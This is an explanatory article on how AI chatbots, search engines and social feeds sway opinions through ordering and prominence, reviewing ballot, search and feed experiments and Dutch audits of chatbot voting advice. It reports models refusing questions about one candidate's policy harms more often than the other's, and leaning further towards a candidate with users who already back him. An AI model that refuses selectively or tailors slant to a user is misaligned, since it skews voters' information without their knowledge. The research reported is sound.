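# How AI systems influence users' views through the order and prominence of what they show

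## Order, prominence and ease of expression

AI systems that answer questions, suggest text or summarise sources can influence their users' views by what they put first, what they describe at length and what they make easy to say. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether their town should close its main street to cars, and both receive the same facts. One answer starts with cleaner air and fewer accidents and ends with lost parking and slower deliveries, while the other gives the facts in reverse order. If the first person then favours the closure more than the second, and the same difference appears across many such pairs, the order caused it. Researchers studied such effects on ballots and in search engines long before they studied them in language models, the systems trained on large amounts of text that power chatbots and writing assistants.

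### Terms

Ordering is the sequence in which a system shows options, arguments or sources. Salience is how much an item stands out because of its position, length, detail or wording, or because it is easy to accept. A chatbot could keep the six facts in the same order and still make accidents more salient than parking by giving accidents four sentences and parking four words.

Ordering and salience are parts of choice architecture, the way options are presented to the person choosing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in their book *Nudge* (2008). In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) call whoever creates the setting of a decision a choice architect, and they count features the chooser never notices as part of that setting. Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012) argue in *Beyond nudges* that no setting is neutral. Their best-known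 example is the default, the option that takes effect when a person does nothing. People pick an option more often when it is the default. Even a form without a pre-ticked box has a default, since doing nothing preserves the status quo. Prose has no neutral order either, because some sentence has to come first, so anyone who calls an order biased needs another order to compare it with.

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing economic incentives. In *Rethinking nudge*, Mongin and Cozic (2018) analyse this definition and find that Thaler and Sunstein's book also uses the word for interventions that exploit failures of rationality and for interventions that reduce the harm from such failures. The first definition suits AI displays best because it covers effects that nobody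 planned.

Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), one large meta-analysis found an average effect of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found that no evidence of an effect remained once they adjusted for the tendency of positive results to get published. An average over so many kinds of intervention is a poor guide to any single one, so the effect of order has to be judged from studies of order.

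Nudging differs from argument, deception and coercion in how it acts on a decision. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, and coercion as forcibly narrowing the options. Nudging alters the choice architecture, or how the options are presented. The chatbot in the street example told no lies and made no threats, and it made no claim about order that a user could rebut.

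The line between ordering and argument is less clear. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents influencing one another, counts framings as persuasion, alongside information and arguments, so long as the target takes them into its reasoning. By that definition, an answer that leads with accidents may already count as persuasion. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of how to classify influence that is neither. An experimenter can avoid this dispute by keeping every sentence and changing only the sequence. Any resulting difference in opinion is an effect of order, however philosophers would classify it, though the test doesn't settle whether such influence is permissible.

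### Position, detail and supplied words

An AI system can make users more likely to choose an item by showing it first or describing it more fully. Johnson and colleagues similarly distinguish between structuring a choice and describing its options. They cite research in which product recommendation tools changed what people bought by making some attributes more prominent than others.

A writing assistant, which proposes text while a person types, can also influence users' views by making an opinion easier to express. Someone writing a post about social media can accept a suggested sentence with a keystroke, while composing a different one takes more work. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, distinguish this from a nudge, which makes a choice convenient, and call the resulting influence on opinion latent persuasion. A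 user who accepts the suggestion reads the favoured view and also puts it forward under their own name.

These routes can operate together. If a chatbot lists one product first and also gives it the longest paragraph, an experiment that compares this answer with a plain one cannot show which change influenced the user.

### Why people respond to order

Attention is part of the explanation, since people often stop reading before the end and may never see a late item. People also remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, and they tend to view the first items more favorably. *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein's (2023) written testimony to the US Senate, reprints a 2015 paper he wrote with Ronald Robertson that reviews the research on these effects of memory and attitude.

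In *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021) describe how earlier options could gain an advantage even when someone considers every option. People usually begin by looking for reasons to pick an option rather than reasons to reject it. As they work down the list, they tire and their short-term memory fills up, so they think of more reasons to pick the early options. A person with no information may simply take the first acceptable name, a habit that the economist Herbert Simon described. A well-informed person whose reasons balance out may also choose based on position.

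Anchoring is relying too heavily on the first piece of information one sees when making a judgment. For example, an opening price can influence a buyer's later estimate of an item's value. The idea goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974. This definition treats anchoring as an error, but Mongin and Cozic question whether it is always a failure of reason, since starting from one value and adjusting it is sometimes a sound procedure. Giving extra weight to the top of a list is also sensible when the list puts the best items first.

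### The examination model

Search companies had a practical reason to put numbers on all this. They wanted to learn from clicks which results were good, but people click high results partly because they are high. Eye-tracking studies had found that users are less likely to look at lower positions. Richardson and colleagues, working on search advertisements, turned that into a simple model, which Gollapudi and Panigrahy (2010) set out in *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias*:

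P(chosen at rank k) = P(examined at rank k) × P(chosen if examined)

In an invented example, two items are equally attractive, and users who look at either one choose it 30% of the time. Users look at the top position 90% of the time and a lower position 30% of the time, so they choose the top item 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time and the lower one 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. This threefold gap comes entirely from how often users look at each position, since nobody misjudges either item. For the lower item to be chosen as often as the top one, 90% of the users who looked at it would have to choose it.

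The same arithmetic shows how to measure a position effect, which is a change in judgment or choice caused only by an item's position. If one item is shown at both ranks, dividing its two rates gives 27% / 9% = 3. This equals 90% / 30% because the item's attractiveness cancels. Gollapudi and Panigrahy did this for many results at once by taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and finding the best fit to a search engine's click records. The method needs results that appeared at more than one rank, because we can't separate a result's quality from the effect of its position if it has only ever appeared at the top.

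The model has known weaknesses. Clicks fall more steeply with position for someone who types "cnn" to reach one site than for someone researching voice recognition, so Gollapudi and Panigrahy let the effect of position vary with the query. People may also stop looking once they have found something good. The rival cascade model, from Craswell and colleagues, accounts for this by assuming that users read from the top and stop at the first click. With the same two items in the first two places, 30% of users click the top one and 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% click the next. If the top item is replaced with one that 80% of viewers choose, the next item's share falls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, though neither its rank nor its quality has changed. Neither model accounts for anchoring, in which the first item alters how a person judges the second after looking at both.

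Position can also reinforce itself when past choices determine the ranking. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic Music Lab study, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. When people could see download counts, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict, especially when the songs were ordered by popularity rather than arranged in a random grid.

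### Ballots

Elections provide some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory, because some US states rotate the order of names on the ballot. New Hampshire rotates them across its 323 voting places, so each candidate is listed first for a roughly equal share of voters. MacInnis and colleagues found that candidates did better when listed first than when listed lower in 90% of 51 tests from primaries in 2000, 2002 and 2004, and in 67% of 33 tests from the general elections of 2012 and 2016. In the 2016 presidential race, Donald Trump gained 1.7 percentage points from being listed first and Hillary Clinton gained 1.5, although hers fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

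Order effects elsewhere have often been larger. In Ohio's biggest counties in 1992 they averaged 2.33 points, but that average includes only races with significant effects, so it overstates the typical effect. In the 2014 Texas primaries every effect was significant, and the average was 5.32 points. Voters in primaries can't use party labels to choose between candidates. The New Hampshire effects were also larger in primaries, and in races with little press coverage, which fits the idea that order matters most when people have little information.

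Ho and Imai, however, found fewer order effects in California. MacInnis and colleagues attribute this to data-entry errors and a failure to control for districts' party leanings, but two of those colleagues, Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick, wrote several of the studies with opposing results. An earlier study of two Colorado counties found no clear effect. For well-known candidates in a general election, a gain of one or two points is a reasonable estimate.

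### Search engines

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson found far bigger effects in the experiments they published in 2015 as *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*. They built a mock search engine with 30 real results about the 2010 Australian election, which their American participants knew almost nothing about. One group saw the pages favouring Julia Gillard at the top and those favouring Tony Abbott at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw a balanced order. Everyone could open all 30 pages. Participants said how they would vote before and after searching.

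Epstein and Robertson reported the outcome as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people backing the candidate the ranking favoured. In an online study of 2,100 Americans, that number rose from 701 to 961 across the two slanted groups, an increase of 37.1%. In a study during India's 2014 election of 2,150 voters who knew the candidates well, it rose by 10.6%. About 99.5% of the Indian participants showed no awareness of the slant, but the researchers had asked only whether anything about the rankings "bothered" them, and concede that this probably missed some who noticed.

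The main criticism concerns the measure. Zweig points out in *Watching the watchers* that it combines gains for rival candidates, whereas a real manipulator would favour only one, and that it is easy to misread as the share of voters who moved. Among everyone who saw a slanted ranking, the net movement was 260 people in 1,400 (about 19%) in the American study and 77 in 2,150 (between 2% and 4%, depending on the candidate) in the Indian one. Even the American control group moved 6% towards Gillard, so some of her gain may be due more to the content of the pages than to their order. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from moderate Republicans in the American study. They were one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and Zweig objects that such a search will produce extreme values by chance.

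The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* reported a further objection, that participants responded immediately to a single source, in isolation, and that its slant was much stronger than any real search would show.

Later studies disagree about how far the effect extends. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication on other topics, cites a series of full or partial replications. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), however, the degree of bias in the results made no difference to how users' attitudes changed. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) may reconcile these findings. Its participants saw results in either a heavily slanted or a balanced order, and the slant predicted their change of opinion only when they clicked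 through to the articles. This is roughly what the examination model predicts, since a ranking works largely by determining what people read.

### What language models add

A search engine mostly ranks pages that other people wrote. In the terms of the examination model, it controls the chance that a user examines an item, but has much less control over how attractive the item then looks. A language model both writes and arranges the items. It determines how many options there are, what each is called, which merits are mentioned and how warmly, so it can affect both factors at once. If users favor the first option in a chatbot's answer over the third, the reason may be position, description or both.

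Displays also differ from user to user. New Hampshire can rotate the order of names on a ballot because there is one list and the state controls it. Search engines had already weakened that safeguard. Epstein and Robertson warned in 2015 that a customised ranking could look balanced when a regulator checked it but be slanted when shown to a voter. Language models add more variation, since two users who type the same question may get different options in different words. Jakesch and colleagues add that a model may be slanted by accident, that the slant may vary with the user, product and context, and that even the developers may be unable to see it. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a system tends to put first, so an auditor has to collect many.

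## How the influence is measured

An audit can establish what a system tends to show people. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that the feed algorithm of the social network X favours posts that clash with users' values. Finding out whether those posts change anyone's views takes an experiment. Influence here means the difference between what a person thinks or does after seeing one display and what the same person would have thought or done after seeing another.

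Let Y(A) be a reader's support for closing the main street after an answer that opens with accidents, and Y(B) the same reader's support after an answer that opens with parking. The influence on that reader is Y(A) − Y(B). Nobody can observe both numbers, because showing the reader one answer after the other would only measure the effect of reading both.

### Random assignment

Researchers instead estimate the average of Y(A) − Y(B) across many people. They randomly assign each person one of the two answers, so the two groups differ beforehand only by chance, which has little effect on the averages when the groups are large. The difference between the groups' average opinions afterwards is the estimate.

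Comparing people who chose their own display would not isolate the display's effect on their views. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of participants who already used X's chronological feed had a college education, against 56% of those on the default feed. Any political difference between the two groups could come from education, or from whatever led people to change the setting.

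Researchers use a control group, which sees the ordinary display or none, to estimate how far opinions would have moved anyway. In Epstein and Robertson's American study, for example, the control group's opinions moved towards Gillard.

To average opinions, researchers record them as numbers on an attitude scale. For example, people may rate how strongly they agree with a statement from 1 to 5, or how warmly they feel towards a group on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely answers spread. The result is the effect size, d. If the averages are 3.4 and 3.2 and the standard deviation is 1, d = (3.4 − 3.2) / 1 = 0.2. The same difference gives d = 0.4 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

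Detecting small effects requires large samples. An experiment needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2 at the usual significance threshold, and about 1,570 for d = 0.1. Smaller experiments mostly miss such effects, and when they do detect one, the estimate tends to be too large.

Researchers can also fool themselves by measuring many outcomes and reporting the one that changed. To guard against this, they can preregister a study by publicly recording their hypotheses, outcome measures and analysis plan before they collect the data, so readers can tell a planned test from a chance finding. Preregistration helps address complaints like Zweig's about the 80% figure for moderate Republicans.

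### What each comparison isolates

The simplest comparison is between people who have an AI assistant and people who don't. Jakesch and colleagues included this comparison in their test of a writing assistant. It measures all of the assistant's effects together, including any effect of simply having help. Comparing two assistants that differ only in their slant isolates the effect of the slant.

A slanted assistant might change minds simply because people read its arguments. To test this, an experimenter can show another group the same text as a static list. If the list shifts opinions as much as the assistant does, reading is enough to explain the shift. A larger shift among the assistant's users suggests that receiving the text as suggestions, or presenting it as their own, adds to the influence.

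The cleanest test of ordering gives two groups the same content in different positions, but it doesn't show why position mattered. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, warn that changing one feature of a description may also change what readers believe about other features. Readers might assume that a chatbot puts its most important point first, or they might just stop reading early, and either would produce the same gap between the groups.

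Asking for people's opinions before the experiment makes the estimate more precise because each person's initial opinion explains much of their final answer. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the sample needed to detect d = 0.2 from about 390 per group to about 140. However, people who have just stated an opinion may try to stay consistent with it. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran different versions of six classic political science experiments with 13,163 people to test this kind of design, and they favour measuring opinions before and after in most cases. Recording opinions weeks earlier should further reduce the tendency to stay consistent, since people are less likely to remember what they said.

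People can change a stated opinion without consequence, so some experiments ask for a choice with real stakes, such as a product that the participant will receive. Others ask afterwards whether people noticed anything. A vague question, like Epstein and Robertson's, can miss people who noticed, while one that describes the slant may lead people to say they saw it even if they didn't.

A crossed design varies two features independently, so every combination occurs. Suppose a chatbot's answer about the street covers accidents in either one sentence or four, and puts them first or last. The averages below are invented and measure support for the closure on a scale from 0 to 100.

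| | Accidents last | Accidents first | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence on accidents | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| Four sentences on accidents | 52 | 62 | 10 |
| Effect of detail | 2 | 8 | |

Moving accidents to the front raises support by 7 points on average, and describing them at length raises it by 5. An experiment that compared only the plainest answer with the most slanted one would find a 12-point gap but could not show how much of it came from each feature. The table also shows an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the other. Moving accidents to the front raises support by 10 points when the passage is long but by only 4 when it is short. With equal groups, the estimate of the 6-point difference between these effects is twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average effect of position, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many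 people.

### From an average to a population

An effect of d = 0.2 is usually negligible for one person but can matter across a population. Suppose views on a yes-or-no question follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the public is evenly split. If a display moves everyone who sees it 0.2 standard deviations towards yes, the people who were just short of yes change from no to yes, and support among those exposed rises from 50% to about 58%. This figure comes from Φ(0.2) = 0.579, where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a value.

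That calculation assumes the shift lasts until people act on it. If half of it fades first, support reaches only 54%. It also assumes everyone is pushed in the same direction, which is doubtful for systems whose answers vary from user to user. If half the users see answers slanted towards yes and the other half see answers slanted equally towards no, individual opinions change but total support stays at 50%.

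The change in support also depends on how the shift is distributed across people. If a tenth of people move by two standard deviations and nobody else moves, the average shift is 0.2 standard deviations, and support rises from 50% to about 55%. Initial support matters as well. If everyone shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, support for a proposal that starts at 20% rises only to 26%. These figures apply only to people who see the display. If a quarter of the public sees it, a rise of 8 points among them adds 2 points overall.

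### Reordering real feeds

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) describe a field experiment they ran to test whether the posts that X ranks highly make people dislike the opposing party. They worked without X's help by asking participants to install a browser extension that intercepted the feed as it loaded, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order.

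Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to check each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. They treated a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention. The researchers then ran two experiments at the same time. In one, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the other, they added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Control groups in both experiments kept their usual feeds.

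The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024. Participants used their feeds normally for three days, then saw reordered feeds for seven. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 were in the one that increased them. All were American Democrats or Republicans. They rated the opposing party on the feeling thermometer before the study and again the day after it ended.

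People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). The data are therefore reasonably compatible with a true effect close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. People who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.48 degrees colder than their control group (0.17 to 4.79). Each result alone is fairly weak evidence, but the effects in the two experiments went in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. The researchers liken the changes to three or more years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. This comparison is only about the size of the changes, not how long they last.

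Few participants realised what the extension had done. When asked whether it had affected their experience, 74.2% said they had noticed no impact, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything" from users' feeds.

In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the posts stayed in the feed for anyone who scrolled far enough, but few people did. Exposure fell by 91.2% compared with the control group, so the new order worked mainly by changing what people read, much as the examination model would predict. The experiment that added hostile posts didn't isolate the effect of order, because it changed the content as well as the ranking. The researchers couldn't access all of X's posts, so they inserted hostile ones from other participants' feeds.

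The sample also limits the result. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. They recruited during a presidential campaign and took no measurements later than the day after the experiment. Some effects may fade quickly. Surveys placed inside the feed showed less anger and sadness among people who saw fewer hostile posts, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

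### Longer trials and X's own algorithm

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the browser method to six months and included Facebook and Reddit as well as X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms meant to make feeds less divisive. When pooled, the algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization, or dislike of the other party compared with one's own, by 0.027 standard deviations. In the bell-curve calculation, a shift that size would move an even split by about one percentage point.

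Only two of the five algorithms did nothing but reorder posts. One raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and it had no significant effect. The other also lowered insulting or outraged posts, and it reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between the two was not significant, so the comparison only weakly suggests that demoting hostile posts reduces polarization more than promoting kind ones. Adding news from a range of credible outlets had a similar effect (0.044), but that changes what is in the feed.

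These effects are very small, but they come from half a year of ordinary use, and the extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where they do most of their scrolling. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

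Both experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed, whereas Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy priorities and current events than those who did not switch. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

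Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A lack of participants can't explain this, because that comparison involved 3,759 people and the one for switching it on only 1,206. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This would also help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months in 2020, found no change in political attitudes. An experiment that removes a display may find no effect even if the display had already influenced users' views.

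The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently to the algorithm, and the researchers could adjust only for the traits they had measured. They also relied mostly on participants to report whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. The researchers compared everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they kept to it, which keeps the groups random but probably understates the effect on those who complied.

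The experiment on X also does not isolate the effect of order, because X's algorithm adds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, hides other posts, and reorders the rest. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, a 2026 audit, has the same limitation. It compares the two feeds and can measure only the full change in exposure. The result from X is therefore good evidence that an algorithm in real use can change political opinions, but weaker evidence about the effect of ranking alone.

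All these experiments compare individuals, but a ranking may also change what content is available. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn what the algorithm rewards and produce more of it. Members of the control group then see those posts too, so comparing them with the treated group misses this effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed made debate as a whole less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no such change in individuals.

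### Threats to the estimates

Participants may guess what a study is for and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by repeating five experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling some of them what the researchers expected. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers didn't reliably change them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports a similar result from 2,254 people, who believed what they were told about the hypothesis but behaved no differently. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, pushed participants towards false results but could not eliminate or reverse any of four classic effects.

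Other estimates are less comforting. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) hinted to participants at the answer they wanted in 11 standard tasks, which gave bounds on demand effects averaging 0.13 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which covers 52 studies, found an average of 0.21, with effects likely to be large in some settings and to run against the hypothesis in others. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) consider the danger limited and good design normally enough to deal with it.

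Whether an effect of 0.13 is "limited" depends on what it is compared with. It would matter little in a study that found d = 0.8, but it is as large as the effect of X's algorithm. The details of the feed experiments give better reasons to trust their results. Most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants didn't notice the reordering, and people who can't tell which group they are in can't easily adjust their answers to suit the researchers. Gauthier and colleagues' participants did know which feed they had, but a wish to please is unlikely to explain why their views became more conservative when they switched the algorithm on and didn't change when they switched it off.

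Online participants may seem immune to hints because they aren't reading closely. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses the suggestion that many of them don't. If so, the absence of demand effects is less reassuring, and careless reading would also hide real effects of order. Paid volunteers differ from other users in other ways too, including their willingness to let researchers install software on their computers.

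Many experiments show people a single display and question them minutes later, before the effect has had time to fade. A recent meta-analysis cited by Stray and colleagues found that attempts to reduce partisan dislike, mostly one-off, shifted feeling-thermometer ratings by 5.4 points on average, compared with 1.5 points in their own six-month trial. The interventions differ, so fading can't account for the whole gap, but an immediate result is a poor guide to the effect months later. These experiments can also underestimate influence, because a single exposure can't reveal an effect that builds up over hundreds of conversations.

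Experimenters often make the slant stronger than users would normally see, because a strong slant's effect is easier to detect. The result shows how much influence a system that slanted could have. Estimating the influence of existing systems also requires knowing how slanted they are, and the effect may not shrink in proportion to the slant. Half the slant could have less than half the effect if readers respond only once one side clearly dominates.

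Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that mock platforms give researchers precise control but little realism, while browser extensions work on real feeds but change only what one person sees on one device. They propose running more experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outside researchers can build their own ranking systems and test them on people's everyday feeds without the company's permission.

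## What chatbots put first when asked how to vote

Shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose. It had tested four well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. *AP warns* (2025) reports that in more than 56% of cases, their first recommendation was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a green-left alliance. One chatbot put one of these two parties first more than 80% of the time.

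### How the Dutch test worked

Studies of political slant usually have no correct answer to compare a chatbot's answer with. For *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, created one using StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting aids that compare a user's views on political statements with the parties' positions. Its researchers used the aids' statements to build voter profiles that each matched a particular party. They gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for the three most suitable parties, and checked whether the advice fitted the party behind each profile.

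Chatbots put the PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Together that is 55%. If twelve parties had equal numbers of profiles, an accurate aid would put one of those two first only about 17% of the time. The liberal parties D66 and VVD came first much less often. The Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB almost never did, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

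The chatbots mostly recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV for right-wing conservative ones, and they almost never recommended parties in the centre. The authority calls this pattern of errors the vacuum-cleaner effect.

The authority concluded that chatbots are unsuitable for voting advice, both because of the distortion and because nobody can trace why a chatbot gave a voter a particular answer. By contrast, voters, researchers and journalists can check how a voting aid works. The authority called on developers to stop people using chatbots for this purpose, and noted that the safeguards some developers had already announced often failed.

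The accuracy finding is solid because each profile had a known best match. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary use, since few voters would type in their views on a long list of statements. An informal test before the same election, described in IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, produced different top recommendations. ChatGPT recommended D66, Grok usually recommended the VVD, Gemini changed its advice partly in response to the chat history, and Copilot declined to advise. The questions, the chatbot versions or chance could explain the difference.

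### Audits of other elections

The authority ran a similar test before the 2026 Dutch municipal elections, this time with five chatbots. Fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a local party, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by Beeble, a company that sells encrypted email. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that researchers in Denmark also found that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. They too advise against using chatbots for voting advice.

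Other audits ask for the model's own choice or views. According to IO+, German researchers in 2022 gave ChatGPT 630 statements from StemWijzer and its German counterpart, and ChatGPT's answers were mostly left-liberal. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 100 times each. Sixteen chose Biden every time. However, a model's own vote is an indirect measure of its advice, because the model could favour one candidate and still match other people to parties correctly.

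Potter and colleagues asked each model 270 questions about the two candidates' policies, covering 45 topics. They asked each question ten times, which gave 48,600 answers. On average, the models wrote 170 words about the benefits of Biden's policies and 147 about the benefits of Trump's, but 144 words about the harms of Biden's policies and 165 about the harms of Trump's. The models also refused to answer 36% of the questions about harms from Biden's policies, compared with 17% of those about harms from Trump's.

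These are differences in prominence, and a user who asked only one of the questions could not have noticed them. But they are weaker evidence of error than the Dutch results, because nobody knows how many words an accurate account of each candidate's policies would need, and equal length would not guarantee equal treatment.

### Where a model's order comes from

The language model behind a chatbot writes one word or part of a word at a time, scoring every possible continuation and then picking one. It doesn't look up a stored ranking of parties. Explaining why a party comes first in an answer therefore means finding what raised the score of its name.

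Some of this pattern comes from the training text. A model learns to predict words from a vast collection of documents, so it is more likely to name a party that people discuss constantly. IO+ gives this as the reason chatbots mainly name large parties. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two largest parties in the outgoing Dutch parliament, which fits the explanation, but the authority's test did not vary the training text and so cannot confirm it.

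Developers then train the model further, using examples of good answers and people's judgments of which answers are better. Potter and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. Before this training, Llama-3-70B chose Biden 85 times out of 100 and Mixtral-8×7B chose him 47 times. Afterwards, both chose him every time. The third model, Qwen1.5-72B, had always chosen him. When the models described the candidates' policies in response to neutral questions, Biden's advantage on a measure of positive wording also grew, from 0.127 to 0.184. The later training strengthened the lean in these models, though the researchers couldn't tell which part of it was responsible.

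Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the model's input. The order in which they list parties then depends partly on how the search engine ranked pages about those parties. An out-of-date page can also move a party up in the answer.

Whoever runs a chatbot can also add instructions that users don't see. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, created liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo by putting hidden text in front of each message. In a political questionnaire, the unmodified model declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none. Companies can also use hidden instructions to apply their own rules on political neutrality.

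Voters who reveal a preference can also get a different answer than they would have got by asking a neutral question. Potter and colleagues had three models talk to voters, and all three leaned towards Biden whoever they were talking to, but more strongly with people who already supported him.

The last step is the choice among the scored continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the top one. If A and B are the only two possible first answers and have scores a and b, then at temperature T:

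P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b) / T))

Suppose answer A's score is 1 higher than answer B's. At temperature 1, the model puts A first 73% of the time and B 27%. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles the difference between them, and the split becomes 88% to 12%. If the system always takes the top-scoring answer, A comes first every time. Out of 1,000 people asking the same question, about 730, about 880 or all 1,000 would see A first, depending on the setting, although the model's scores are the same.

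A low temperature can therefore make a model with a slight preference give the same answer every time. An auditor who gets the same answer 100 times knows which option is ahead, but not by how much. At temperature 1, a score difference of 5 gives P(A) = 99.3%, so the model would produce 100 identical answers about half the time. With a difference of 10, it would almost always do so. The unanimous votes for Biden likewise don't show how strong the preference for him was.

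The party a chatbot names first also affects the rest of its answer, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. Once it has named a party, it tends to give reasons for choosing that party. So even when two parties are nearly tied, the answer can become a confident paragraph in favour of one.

### Model position bias

When a chatbot compares options in its input, such as parties on a web page it has retrieved, it may favour one because of its position. This model position bias affects what the chatbot recommends. The position effect on people then occurs when someone reads the recommendation, so the arbitrary order of options in a source can influence a user twice.

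Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured bias in models acting as shopping assistants. They showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, usually with a sales phrase such as "Our best-selling model" attached to one of them, and raised that product's price in steps. Each product appeared first in half of the trials, so a model that ignored position would have chosen the first option 50% of the time. GPT-4o chose it in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. When the sales phrase had little effect on the model's choice, the figure rose to about 65%. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the first option about 97% of the time.

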